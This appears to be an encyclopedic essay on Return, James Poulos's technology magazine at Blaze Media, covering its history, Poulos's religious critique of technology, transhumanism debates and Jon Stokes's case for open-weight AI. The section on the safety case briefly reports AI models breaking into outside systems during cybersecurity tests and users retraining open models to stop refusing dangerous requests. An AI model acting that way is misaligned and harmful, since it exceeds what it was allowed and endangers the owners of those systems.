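# Return, James Poulos's technology publication at Blaze Media

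## What Return is and how it came to Blaze Media

Return is an American technology publication. The writer James Poulos started it in about 2022 at New Founding, a conservative business group. Blaze Media, a much larger conservative news and broadcasting company, had bought it by October 2023. At the time of the sale, Return already had an online edition, a print quarterly and a following. It appears on Blaze's website, and Poulos has a show on Blaze's streaming channel.

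Poulos gave the fullest account of Return's purpose about two years after it started, in Blaze Media's *Announcing Frontier magazine*, which introduced the magazine that grew out of the quarterly. He recalled a lack of media coverage of "tech, culture, politics, and spirituality" and a conviction that allies of technology could be more than "simps, propagandists, or worshippers" (a simp, in internet slang, is a fawning admirer). This was a recollection in a piece that also offered subscriptions, not a founding manifesto. When Blaze Media announced that it had bought Return, it described it more blandly as a publication on the commerce and culture of the tech industry whose community promoted healthy digital habits. That description seems very different from Poulos's, and it left out religion, the part that interested him most.

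Return's writers argue with other people's hopes for technology, and those hopes have names. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Techno-optimism is the view that faster technological progress is the main route to a better life. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. Return's own outlook is human-first: technology must serve human beings as they are and not replace or remake them. (The label is a description, not the magazine's motto.)

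Readers need a few more terms to follow Return's writing on AI. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers or users intend. Decentralised AI is AI that people run on their own devices from freely available model files, instead of through a large company's servers. New Founding also uses the word "aligned", but for founders and investors who share the firm's outlook. That usage is unrelated to AI, as is the name of Return's sister publication, Align.

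A fairly small group made the magazine. Matthew Peterson co-founded New Founding, developed its media brands, and then became Blaze's editor in chief. Peter Gietl was Return's managing editor. Katherine Dee, who writes about internet culture, and Isaac Simpson, who has reported on young founders of Californian startups, helped remake the print edition. The contributors included Jon Askonas, a political scientist at the Catholic University of America; the essayist Chris Morgan; and Jon Stokes, a co-founder of the technology site Ars Technica, who wrote about AI.

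### Poulos before Return

Poulos came to technology from political theory. He holds a doctorate in government from Georgetown University, and his page at the Claremont Review of Books lists him as a 2010 Publius Fellow of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank in California. His first book, *The Art of Being Free* (2017), was about Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in the 1830s and wrote *Democracy in America*. Law & Liberty, an online journal he wrote for, listed him as a contributing editor of the journal *American Affairs* and a fellow at the Center for the Study of Digital Life.

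In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 156*, Poulos explained how his work on Tocqueville led him to technology. His Tocqueville book appeared on the weekend of the 2017 presidential inauguration. It argued that Americans are a restless people who stay free only by continually meeting in public, face to face. The country then spent several years doing more or less the opposite. Poulos concluded that if a political theorist could not explain why his message had been so completely rejected, his discipline might not deserve to survive. His explanation was that digital technology had come to dominate the world in a way no group of people could, and he set about learning media theory as a beginner. He developed this explanation in *Human Forever* (2021), which came shortly before Return.

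During those years he also co-founded *The American Mind*, the Claremont Institute's combative online magazine, and served as its executive editor. *How the Claremont Institute Became a Nerve Center of the American Right* (Zerofsky, 2022) opens with an editorial that the magazine's editors published two days after the 2020 presidential election. In "The Fight Is Now", they warned that Democrats were all but declaring victory before the count was over, and insisted that the contest had only begun. Poulos had therefore spent the years before he founded Return in the intellectual wing of the Trump-era right rather than in the technology press, and most of the friends and backers he could call on came from the same political circles.

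### New Founding and the sale

MediaPost's *Blaze Media Acquires 'Return' And 'Align'*, a trade report on the sale, described New Founding as a venture firm and talent network with a conservative orientation. Media was not its main business. It brought together investors, founders and job seekers who wanted to deal with people of similar convictions. Its chief executive, Nate Fischer, also co-founded American Reformer, a Protestant organisation with a journal of social and political thought. In *Build the Country You Want to Live In*, an interview with Fischer, the hosts summarised the firm's purpose in religious terms. They said it trusted the entrepreneurial judgment of people "created in God's image", whereas society preferred technocratic and bureaucratic substitutes. That purpose is close to Return's theme, though Poulos would name the machine, rather than the bureaucrat, as the substitute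 for human judgment.

A magazine could help a firm of this kind meet like-minded founders to invest in. Poulos remembered Return's supporters rallying in person as well as online and in print, above all in Austin, Dallas, Miami, New York and Los Angeles, and such an investor would have wanted to meet much the same people. This is partly inference, because Fischer and Peterson have left no detailed public account of why they wanted the publication. Poulos wrote that someone "asked" him to "spin up" Return, but he didn't name the person. On Rutt's show he appeared as its co-founder and publisher, whereas later biographies call him simply its founder. The wording suggests that the idea was at least partly New Founding's.

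Return probably launched in 2022, though the exact month is unclear. It existed by the time of the conversation with Rutt, which took place that year, when Russia was already fighting in Ukraine and the pandemic had lasted a little over two years. Writing in about autumn 2024, Poulos said the request to start Return had come "a couple of years" earlier. A launch in late 2021 remains possible.

Blaze's announcement of the purchase is undated too, but it must predate 24 October 2023, when Advanced Television's *Blaze Media announces subscription-only business model* (2023) described Return and Align as "recently acquired". The parties did not disclose the terms. Peterson joined Blaze as editor in chief, and Poulos became editor at large while remaining editorial director of Return. New Founding kept its venture programme, startup accelerator and recruitment services.

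In the announcement, Fischer said the deal was a sign that more people now saw how much depended on "aligned business and technology for the right". He meant that the political movement needed its own companies and technology, and that media could help build them. Poulos's concern with what technology does to the soul was different but compatible, and for a while the two projects shared a budget. Return was therefore partly philosophy and partly coalition-building.

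Blaze had simpler reasons for the purchase. Tyler Cardon, its chief executive, said the company wanted to add Return and Align to its offering and show them to a broader audience. According to Puck, a media and politics news outlet, the broadcaster Glenn Beck founded The Blaze in 2010, and in 2018 it merged with CRTV, the radio host Mark Levin's network, because companies in the market had come to need scale. It later raised money from investors including members of the billionaire DeVos family. The purchase also suited Blaze's new subscription model. In October 2023 Blaze dropped display advertising from its news site and began charging $5 a month, which Peterson presented as an escape from censorship by "Big Tech and their advertising networks". Subscribers were to get new lifestyle and technology sections, which Align and Return could supply, and Return's focus on independence from large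 technology companies fit the sales pitch very well.

The size of Return's readership is unknown. In the sale announcement, Blaze said Align had hundreds of thousands of subscribers but said only that Return had a "community". Blaze Media (2018), on a company page revised in June 2026, reports a monthly audience of more than 64 million, but that figure covers the whole company's video, podcasts, radio, newsletters and social media. The trade press reported the sale largely in the company's own words and gave no estimate for Return. Return's influence is therefore easier to trace through its writers than through the number of its readers.

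### From Return's quarterly to Frontier

After the sale, Return's articles ran on Blaze's own website. Poulos wrote that Blaze had bought Return partly to expand its print quarterly. Blaze later launched *Frontier* as the quarterly's successor, and Poulos became its editorial director. He credited Peterson, Gietl, Dee and Simpson with transforming the quarterly into *Frontier*, which he called "the culmination of the mission and ethos of Return and Blaze Media".

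The first issue probably came out in late October or November 2024, and in January 2025 at the latest, but the exact date is not established. Blaze Media's *About Frontier* (2024) is dated 28 October 2024, and the stories in its *Issue 02 / Winter 2025* (2025) are all dated 1 February 2025.

Peterson set out the magazine's aims in an opening statement, Blaze Media's *A Movement, A Market, America*. He borrowed the historian Frederick Jackson Turner's idea that the American frontier was a region rather than a line, a thinly settled space where people could leave behind what had gone wrong in the old towns and build differently. He argued that modern Americans live under bureaucracy, regulation and "woke capital" as though no such space were left, and that they have lost an inner frontier by numbing themselves with screens. Much of this is characteristic of Return. Peterson quoted the media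 theorist Marshall McLuhan, addressed readers who "still love the human", and ended by hoping to hear the voice of God in the wilderness.

The first issue still covered a good deal of technology. Mary Harrington wrote against what Peterson, introducing her essay, called a rising "Cyborg Theocracy". Matt Taibbi described his work on the Twitter Files, internal documents showing how the company had moderated political speech, and Simpson profiled startups that were trying to make rain and cheap nuclear power. Other pieces covered churchgoing, hurricanes, manual labour and bourbon. All of these articles appeared in *Frontier*, and writing for that magazine does not make someone a Return writer.

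Later issues moved further away from technology. In Blaze Media's *Editor's Letter* for the third issue, in summer 2025, Gietl described the goal as "the first premium lifestyle magazine for conservative people", and the issue's features included Michigan's Beaver Island and a reporter's memories of Detroit. Blaze Media's *Issue 04 / Autumn 2025* (2025) promised coverage of hiking gear and cocktails, along with a piece that would "take tech to the movies". By the fifth issue, in winter 2026, Blaze Media had a new editor-in-chief, Chris Bedford, whose letter focused on Texas, handmade cowboy hats and antique dresses (Blaze Media, 2026). It mentioned AI once, as the "AI slop" from which a well-printed magazine could offer relief. Poulos's claim of continuity holds for the first issue but is hard to sustain for the fifth, which treated technology mainly as something to get away from.

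Return fell slightly short of its quarterly schedule, taking six seasons to publish five issues. It is unclear whether a sixth has appeared.

### Return in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Return had no visible place of its own on Blaze's website. The site's menu offered Tech, Lifestyle, *Frontier* and commentator Jason Whitlock's brand Fearless, but neither Return nor Align. Blaze's list of its products also omits both. Poulos's *At 250, America's fate is wonderfully unwritten* (2026), in which he told readers not to let "the AI chaos" frighten them, ran under Tech in July. His *Sorry, Bill Gates. We're sitting out this apocalypse* (2026), in which he mocked Gates's warnings of crisis, ran in the opinion section on 1 November.

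Blaze seems to have absorbed Return into the technology section it created in October 2023, and gradually stopped using the name. It still covers the same subjects. Blaze introduces the Tech section by warning that readers can no longer "sit back and let technology happen to us", and promises to help them live "a more human way of life in a digital world". The topics it lists range from AI and cryptocurrency to government surveillance and transhumanism. All of this would have fit what Poulos was publishing in Return in 2022.

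Return may have ended, but there is no date for its end. The name still appears in biographies. In May 2026, *James Poulos* (2026), a page from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where he is a non-resident senior fellow, described him as the founder of Return, Blaze's editor at large, and still the editorial director of *Frontier*. Gietl's author page at Blaze lists him as Return's managing editor. Peterson, who brought Return from New Founding, is listed on his page as Blaze's former editor in chief.

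## Why Poulos treats digital technology as a religious question

Poulos had worked out most of Return's religious outlook before the magazine existed. In *Human, Forever* (2021), he argued that digital technology has badly shaken Americans' belief in their country and in themselves, and that many now hope or fear that machines will take over the role of God. He wrote the book in three weeks, after thinking about the subject for about five years. Return later ran an excerpt from the book's first chapter.

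In the excerpt, Poulos doesn't number his claims, and much of the prose is closer to prophecy than to philosophy. But the argument has five steps:

1. Electric media, above all film and television, strengthened the human imagination.
2. American power and self-belief rested on imagination. The United States led the world by producing dreams that other people wanted to share.
3. Digital machines strengthen machine memory instead, and they do sweeping things that nobody asked them to do.
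4. Americans therefore lose faith in their country and in themselves, because the thing they did best no longer rules the world.
5. Many of them then look for a digital god.

Poulos uses "digital swarm" to mean all the programs, apps, algorithms, bots and virtual worlds that people have built, taken together as one environment. A reviewer at The Worthy House, a book-review site, noted that in Poulos's account the swarm acts even though it has no soul or intelligence. The reviewer also approved of the fact that his argument doesn't depend on the arrival of strong AI.

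The contrast between imagination and memory comes from McLuhan, who treated every medium as an extension of some human capacity. On The Jim Rutt Show, Poulos said that a new medium sharpens some faculties and dulls others, usually in ways its makers didn't intend. Luther wanted to reform one church, but print helped produce rival churches and readings of scripture that horrified him. Television rewarded the most imaginative people, whereas computers keep a record of what happened. Poulos gave his plainest example in "God and Man at Google", an essay for the Claremont Review of Books: governors broke their own COVID lockdowns, people filmed riots on their phones, and the national story had to compete with digital records.

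Poulos's argument that lost faith leads to a digital god depends on his belief that human beings can't stop worshipping. In the conversation with Rutt, he cited Tocqueville's view that religion is the permanent state of mankind, and Calvin's that people are factories of idols. If he is right, people who lose one object of worship will look for another.

Poulos had a theory of government before he had one of technology. In a 2009 interview quoted by Mere Orthodoxy, he described a "pink police state", whose subjects give up political liberty in exchange for more personal licence. He developed the idea in The Federalist's *Welcome To The Pink Police State* (2014), taking the image from a Marilyn Manson video in which riot police dressed in pink embrace. Such a state pursues health and safety at the expense of liberty but leaves plenty of room for pleasure. In a second essay, quoted by The New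 Atlantis, he added that its policing runs through "trillions of transactions online and off". People who have already traded self-government for safety may not much mind if machines replace officials.

### Memory, churches and Bitcoin

Poulos argues that if machines now remember better than people do, people should practise remembering. He means this literally, and wants fathers to tell their sons where the family came from and what happened to it. He puts his hope in the "First Generation", the children who will reach adulthood with no memory of life before digital technology, but whose parents can still describe it to them.

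Poulos also expects the historic churches to matter more as machines improve. In Return, he argued that organised religion would have a decisive role in an age of AI, but that theocracy would make this role impossible in America. He revived the word *symphonia*, the Byzantine term for the ideal of church and state working in harmony.

Poulos sold *Human, Forever* for Bitcoin, starting with 100 leather-bound copies at $600 each, which he said sold out in about 25 hours. He ends the book by recommending data centres built on Bitcoin, where communities would keep archives of the culture they value, and he compares the centres to cathedrals and monasteries. The notes to Other Life's podcast episode *Human Forever with James Poulos* also list Urbit, a network of personal servers that lets people hold their own data instead of leaving it with a large company. The blurb on the book's Goodreads page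 also claims a constitutional right to buy powerful processors.

This is the least convincing part of the programme. A Bitcoin ledger is machine memory, which Poulos blames for the crisis, and owning the machine doesn't change that. In his Claremont essay, he complained that the technology writer George Gilder had praised such ledgers without saying who would use them or what kind of culture they would make. The same objection applies to Poulos's own data centres.

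### Idols and catechisms

Poulos does not oppose technology as such. He told Rutt that human enhancement would continue and that science would get better at extending life. He objects to accelerationism partly because of its pace, since he thinks people need time to understand an innovation before they can master it, and partly because of where it leads. *Human, Forever* predates e/acc, and one of its main targets is the design theorist Benjamin Bratton, who writes calmly about human beings giving way to whatever comes next. Poulos thinks this kind of acceleration leads from the cyborg to the posthuman.

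Poulos also has a theological reason, which he draws from Jesus's parable in which wheat and weeds must grow together until the harvest. He takes this to mean that nobody may bring the day of judgment forward. He applied the lesson to technologists who believe that the world will fall apart unless they get full control to push towards a "singularity", the point at which machines outrun human understanding. The lesson also applies to Christians who see AI as the apocalypse. In Blaze Media's *How you survive the impending AI takeover*, Poulos said it "bums me out" when people look at technology as "an evil god".

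By 2024 Poulos was criticizing e/acc by name. The notes to The New Founding Podcast's *Men Will Literally Airstrike Data Centers Before Going to Theraphy* (2024), an interview with him, include the question of whether e/acc and techno-optimism are "a new form of pagan idolatry". An idol is something people make and then treat as the highest power. Poulos thinks idolaters often know this but carry on, telling themselves that they are only pretending to worship.

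Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, has made it easier to accuse the movement of idolatry. According to joebot.xyz's *Techno-Religion Will Snare the Unbeliever*, Verdon called e/acc "a form of spirituality" and hoped it could fill a "religion-shaped void". But he also called it compatible with many existing religions. Wanting more nuclear power and faster chips doesn't make a Christian an idolater. The charge fits people who would let technological growth determine what human beings are for, and Poulos would have to show that this describes most of the movement.

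Poulos's alternative is to "catechize the bots". To catechize is to teach a religion's doctrine, usually by question and answer. Poulos thinks search engines and AI models will inevitably carry somebody's moral assumptions, so the dispute is over whose. His proposal is close to AI alignment, except that he wants the values to come from a religion. *Digital Disaster*, a friendly review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books, explains the phrase as making machines work according to the needs of our souls. Poulos writes that even catechized bots are "no more than instruments", so nobody would be converting them.

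In the book, Poulos says American bots will need several catechisms, because the country can't draw on a single religion. In the Claremont essay, he wrote that the choice would be between wokeness and the God of the Bible. These positions are hard to reconcile. If communities may teach their own machines, progressive communities may too, and a Christian has little reason to object to a model with progressive values unless everyone has to use it. The book's pluralist position is better, and it more or less requires decentralised AI.

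### Whether the argument holds

Poulos's argument relies heavily on the claim that a medium can change what a people believes. His own history counts against the idea that the medium alone determines the effect. He writes that "America thrived on electricity" while "Europe grew sick". If the same medium had opposite effects, something else must have made the difference, such as religion, wealth, or the fact that the world wars did not devastate American cities.

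In a more careful version of the argument, Poulos told Rutt that a medium works like an environment, not like one billiard ball hitting another. An environment favours some abilities over others, and the result depends on who lives in it. By this reasoning, America suffers from digital machines because it had relied so heavily on imagination, and a civilisation that rests on memory should cope better. Poulos offers China as an example. Yet ten pages earlier he cites China's "lying flat" movement, whose members refuse to marry, buy homes or work hard, as a sign of the despair that afflicts young people everywhere.

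Timing is also a problem. Americans' trust in their government fell steeply between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s, when television was at its height. Trust in government isn't the same as faith in America, but a medium that sustained the national dream would presumably have slowed the fall. And when a video shows a governor breaking lockdown rules, surely the governor's conduct does some of the damage.

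The claim about control is even weaker. In the excerpt, Poulos says that digital entities are "already, out of control". Rutt asked him whether such language was hyperbole. Poulos replied that the major powers were scrambling to control the machines and that China was moving very fast, using bots "to keep everyone in line". This is an odd defence, because a government that can do that has a good deal of control. Rutt pointed out that a governor of California could shut down Facebook and arrest its managers, and that men with guns still have the final say. Poulos answered that states now wage war through information, and that these weapons often operate regardless of their creators' plans. Both points may be true, but neither makes the governor less able to act.

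Human mastery makes most sense here as something local, as when a family decides when a child gets a phone or a parish runs its own server. Late in the book, Poulos says that the world is under digital "sway" but not digital "control", and he denies that any person or faction can rule the whole swarm. Local mastery is still possible, just as households can keep budgets although nobody rules the world economy. Rutt's experience fits this reading well. He gave up his smartphone for a flip phone in 2019, found the change empowering, and reminded Poulos that "we can say no".

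Local mastery creates two problems for Poulos's argument, though. If people can say no to technology, he should withdraw his opening line that America is now "technology's slave". Local mastery is also not enough to meet his closing demand that the power of computers be "forever divided", because a parish can't break up a cloud company. That would take a state, and Poulos distrusts the American one.

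Poulos doesn't say what would prove him wrong, and his claim about worship is the hardest to test. Some literal cases exist, though the following two are anecdotes about unusual people. Greg Epstein's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes Way of the Future, which the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered as a church devoted to an AI "Godhead". A columnist in The Irish Times (2025) described the podcaster Joe Rogan suggesting that Christ might return as an AI.

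The Immanent Frame's *The Future of the Religious Past* (2026) provides better evidence, drawing on interviews with programmers who found that complex software felt "alive" to them. It raises the possibility that this supports the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski's theory that magic arises where people can neither understand nor control their surroundings. That would link loss of control to something like religious feeling, as Poulos does. But people can find software uncanny without worshipping it. An article in Return conceded that most people had not reached "explicit abject worship of the machine", but insisted that millions worship technology implicitly.

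Without a test for implicit worship, any heavy phone user counts as a believer and any denial counts as self-deception. Poulos told Rutt that people turn to machines in worship when they want to hand over their responsibilities, so researchers could check whether people defer to a machine on moral questions even when they have good reason to think it wrong. The claim about national faith is easier to test. If faith in America fell as far among people who rarely go online as among heavy users, the argument would be somewhat weaker. Poulos could reply that the digital environment also affects people who rarely go online, but he would then need to show that people lose faith in their countries roughly as digital media spread there.

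### Transhumanism as the hard case

Transhumanism raises the question of what Return's human-first outlook forbids. Poulos does not object to making people stronger or longer-lived, but he does object to leaving the human form behind. He told Rutt that adding even 100 years to the human lifespan wouldn't be posthuman, and pointed out that people in the Old Testament live for centuries. When his friend Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, argued for increasing human strength and lifespan, Poulos called this "human maxing". In Return, however, he warned that using technology to transform people out of their "sacred God-created form" would end in "obliteration".

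In the same 2022 conversation, he called a godlike artificial general intelligence farfetched, partly because by some estimates it would need the whole planet's energy output. AI systems have since become far more capable using a tiny fraction of that energy, so this argument now looks weak. He also asked why anyone should want to build such a thing, which is still a fair question.

Katarina Pfister, an editor at Blaze News and *Frontier*, is much stricter. In Blaze Media's *Transhumanists*, she argues that transhumanism continues eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who is born. Julian Huxley, the biologist who coined the term "transhumanism", was a eugenicist. In her view, transhumanists who want a transcendent race have the same aim as eugenicists who wanted a super race, and only the capacity differs. She also argues from human dignity, using a Spider-Man film whose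 villain injects himself with a lizard gene and declares that human beings are feeble and could be so much more. She says audiences recoil because they already believe that being human is sacred.

Several of her facts are wrong. She attributes Huxley's remark that the human species can "transcend itself" to a 1927 book, *Religion Without Revelation*, but Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, an entry in an encyclopedia of anthropology, places it in a 1957 essay. The man she calls "Oxford professor Max Moore" is Max More, who left Britain for a doctorate at the University of Southern California and became head of Alcor, a company that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. Charles Galton Darwin, whom she names as Huxley's partner in founding the movement, was Charles Darwin's grandson, not his cousin.

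These corrections don't hurt her case much. Farman also describes Huxley as a eugenicist, and the later date means that he named transhumanism after the Second World War, when people knew where eugenics had led. The content of the essay weakens her case more, because Huxley wrote about the inner life and "techniques of spiritual development" and left out reproductive technology and machines. Even in the passage that Pfister quotes, he wants "man remaining man".

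Farman reports that transhumanists see themselves instead as heirs of humanism and the Enlightenment, and argue that people have always changed along with their tools. Many are also libertarians. This matters because the worst of eugenics was what governments did to people without their consent, above all forced sterilisation, whereas an adult who chooses a gene therapy consents to it. The transhumanist organisation Humanity+ also says it wants longer lives "for all humanity" rather than for an elite.

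A movement's origins don't determine its worth. Modern statistics owes a great deal to the eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, and people still calculate correlations. But a bad history is a reason to check for the original fault, in this case contempt for people as they are and a readiness to override them. Some transhumanists do show that contempt. Farman quotes Robert Ettinger, the father of cryonics, who wrote that "Human stupidity is formidable", and describes others who expect machine intelligence to make human beings obsolete. Pfister's case would have been stronger if she had started with these examples.

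The film also gives her argument little support. Its villain tries to release a serum over New York that would turn people into lizards without their consent, and audiences may object only to that. Spider-Man is enhanced too, by a spider's bite, and audiences cheer him. Pfister partly admits the difficulty when she writes that superheroes often share their villains' traits and differ only in defending human dignity, which implies that enhancement alone doesn't violate that dignity.

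Poulos's distinction is easier to defend. It roughly matches one that Farman reports between carbon-based transhumanism, which alters bodies, and silicon-based transhumanism, which pursues machine minds. Poulos challenged the hope of uploading a mind by asking Rutt why people who dismiss the soul as a figment should believe in a consciousness that they can "suck" out of a person and put into a machine. Transhumanists answer that a mind is fundamentally information, which a computer could also hold. They disagree with him about what a person is, and no experiment has settled that.

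Cases like edited embryos and brain implants fall between a longer life and an uploaded mind, and people are more likely to face them. Poulos told Rutt that some enhancements would be "disfiguring", but he gave no rule for telling which.

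## Jon Stokes on control of AI models and the danger of despair

Poulos wants communities to own their machines and teach them their own values, but he says little about how the machines work. Jon Stokes, the Ars Technica co-founder who wrote about AI for Return, has an engineering background. He also wrote a popular book on microprocessor architecture, according to New York Encounter's short biography, *Jon Stokes*. According to Blaze's author note, he studied computer engineering at Louisiana State University and later earned two graduate degrees in the humanities at Harvard. He describes himself as a practising Christian.

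Stokes also sells AI. He and Devin Wenig, a former chief executive of eBay, founded Symbolic AI to make research, writing and editing tools for publishers. Roush (2026), in *Dow Jones strikes deal with AI company*, relayed a report that Dow Jones Newswires had become the first team at News Corp to make Symbolic a core part of its work. The company seems to run on other firms' models, so Stokes gains when models are cheap, there are many suppliers and regulation is light. Readers can fairly consider this financial interest when weighing his claims about AI, since he tends to consider what other people stand to earn when he reads theirs.

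### The case for decentralised AI

In early 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave an interview about AI in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Neither knew yet how it would make money, but Altman called it "inconceivable" that they wouldn't work out how to "ring the cash register on it". Stokes took up the remark in *Regulating AI won't protect Americans; it's about Big Tech having a monopoly*, an essay now on Blaze Media's website. He seems to have written it months before Blaze bought Return, so it very probably ran in Return first.

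Stokes argued that a company selling advertisements, subscriptions or single queries earns money only if people come to its servers to ask their questions. They have less reason to come if they can get the answers at home, so he considered how large a file that would require. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, takes up between 2.5 and 4.5 gigabytes, although its developers trained it on 240 terabytes of images, more than 50,000 times as much data. By analogy, Stokes guessed that a file of roughly 3 gigabytes, the size of a large mobile game, might answer 75% of people's everyday questions. A newspaper could then publish an app that answered questions from its own archive, and a recipe site could offer its own bot, without involving Microsoft or Google. He concluded that those two companies would first have to "kill decentralized AI" to make their business model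 work.

The comparison with Stable Diffusion is the weak step in Stokes's argument. Losing detail matters much less in a picture of a dog, which doesn't have to match any particular dog, than in an answer about the dose of a medicine, which has to be right. Stokes admitted that models made up facts and needed a lot of computing power, and he expected engineers to reduce both problems. His design also helps, because an app that can look things up on Wikipedia or in a newspaper's archive doesn't have to store every fact in the model.

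Stokes described how a ban might come about without any new law. Google and Apple could keep the apps out of their app stores, and Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, which host and deliver much of the web, could refuse the files. He thought people were already preparing to justify this by citing copyrighted training data, hate speech, disinformation and faked pornography of real people. He predicted, though he hoped he was wrong, that within five years the platforms would probably treat unauthorised model files as contraband and everyone would still be sending their queries to Big Tech's servers.

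### How the forecast is doing

The five years end in early 2028, but the prediction about contraband already looks wrong. The model files Stokes had in mind consist of numbers called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that training adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers, which encode much of what a model has learned. A model is called open-weight when its developer publishes them.

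The Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open-weight model in January 2025. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that observers have predicted ever since that Beijing would stop such releases, but that they have continued. OpenAI, whose chief executive had provoked Stokes's essay, released open-weight models in August 2025, according to an article reposted on longform.social.

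The nearest thing to the ban he feared came in July 2026. On 16 July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3, and it published the weights eleven days later. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) reported that independent measures put the model within one generation of the best American ones. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described signs that the government might ban such models, which could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, relayed an anonymous source's claim that leading AI companies or their allies were lobbying for a ban. This is almost exactly what Stokes's theory predicts.

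But most of the industry then took the other side. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*, 179 companies signed a letter against restrictions, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined them later. Google and Amazon own two of the four services that Stokes had expected to enforce the ban. OpenAI and Google may have signed partly out of embarrassment, since Masnick (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that they did so only after coverage had focused on their absence. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban but wants tighter controls on distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. Masnick thinks this amounts to banning whatever makes open models good.

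Stokes was wrong to treat Big Tech as having a single interest. A company that depends on subscriptions to a closed model loses money when people run free ones. Nvidia, which organised the letter, sells the chips that free models run on, and Amazon rents out servers, so both earn money whoever made the model.

He also misjudged the reasons people would give for a ban. Officials who wanted one in 2026 talked about China and cyberattacks, not copyright or hate speech, and by October they still hadn't imposed it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors instead. In November, AsiaOne carried a Reuters report, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), that the administration might make companies reveal which Chinese models they use,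 to discourage their use without new restrictions. Such a rule would stigmatise the models, which is much milder than treating the files as contraband.

His prediction about where people would send their queries is holding up much better. American companies still generally keep their best models on private servers, and hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. Open weights seem to have mattered more to businesses. *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they are warming to the Chinese models. A firm that runs Kimi K3 on rented machines doesn't depend on OpenAI, but this is still far from the file on a phone that Stokes imagined. Convenience seems to have been enough to keep most people on the companies' servers without a ban on model files.

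### The safety case and his replies

Critics of open release point out that nobody can undo it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. Khawam (2026) stressed in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company loses this control once it publishes the weights. Users can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. This loss of control has become more serious as models have become better at hacking. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These were closed models, so keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee safety, but their makers could at least switch them off.

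Stokes's main reply in 2023 was that the companies that would gain from a ban have a strong incentive to find open models dangerous. That is a reason to check their claims but not to reject them, because a claim can be true even if the company making it stands to profit.

Stokes also had a more technical reply to people who wanted to slow AI down. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Stokes called the request "fundamentally nonsensical" in a thread reposted as Upcarta's *In which I survey the AI safety wars*. He borrowed the term "gain of function" from virology, where it means making a pathogen more capable. He argued that nobody can stop the research that makes models more capable while letting the rest of AI research continue. This may be a fair objection to a pause, but it doesn't help the case for open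 release, because a laboratory can continue all its research without publishing its models' weights.

Stokes's broadest argument is that fear of AI could produce something worse than AI. He made it in a reply to an article on AI risks by Jon Askonas, another Return contributor, and the economist Samuel Hammond. In the opening, which RealClearBooks' *AI Will Make Spam Worse* reproduced, he endorsed their advice to focus on risks people can foresee and manage, and not to let dread of an apocalypse lead them to support "a global, anti-AI Leviathan". He calls Askonas a "RETURN contributor", so the reply probably ran in Return.

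He objected, however, to their recommendations on spam, phishing and disinformation, all of which he expected language models to make more common and more effective. That expectation has held up. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) describes old kinds of fraud that AI is making worse. It attributes the difference between good and bad uses to power, an explanation that would suit Stokes. The same tool helps a citizen write to a legislator and helps a corporation fake public opinion on a large scale. It concludes that everyone should have the tool and that someone must still prevent the fraud. Preventing the fraud is the harder part for anyone who wants models to run outside a company's control.

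Stokes's *How To Regulate AI, If You Must* (2023), published in his own newsletter and not in Return, accepted that rules were certain to come. He expected the first ones to address past problems and do more harm than good, and he was "by and large not a fan" of the people writing them. Yet he also saw a rare chance for people who build AI and write about it to set the terms of a debate that would last for generations. Rules on open models have come more slowly than he expected. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House's framework of August 2026 relied on voluntary cooperation and left open models out. In October 2026, Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) still found it unclear whether American law would count weights as speech.

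The safety case against publishing AI models is strong for the most capable ones, especially those that can hack, but weak for what Stokes described in 2023, a small file that answers questions about recipes and the news. He would have a better argument if he defended the small file separately.

### Fine-tuning as a dispute over a canon

Whoever controls a model also decides what values it starts with. Stokes discussed this in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, a 2026 essay for *Frontier* that is otherwise largely about the politics of AI. A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it, including much of the internet, and can then continue almost any kind of writing. Its makers then fine-tune it, training it further to behave in a particular way. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it examples of good answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning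 from human feedback, people rate the model's own answers, and the makers adjust its weights to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely.

Stokes thinks a chatbot gets its moral outlook mainly from fine-tuning. He calls the arguments over it "canon debates", comparing them to ancient arguments about which books belong in a library or a scripture. His best evidence is a statement by OpenAI's researchers that their method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, fitted the model "to the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the people who rated the answers and the researchers themselves. Stokes also says the people making these choices are mostly engineers and probably in their twenties, but he gives no evidence.

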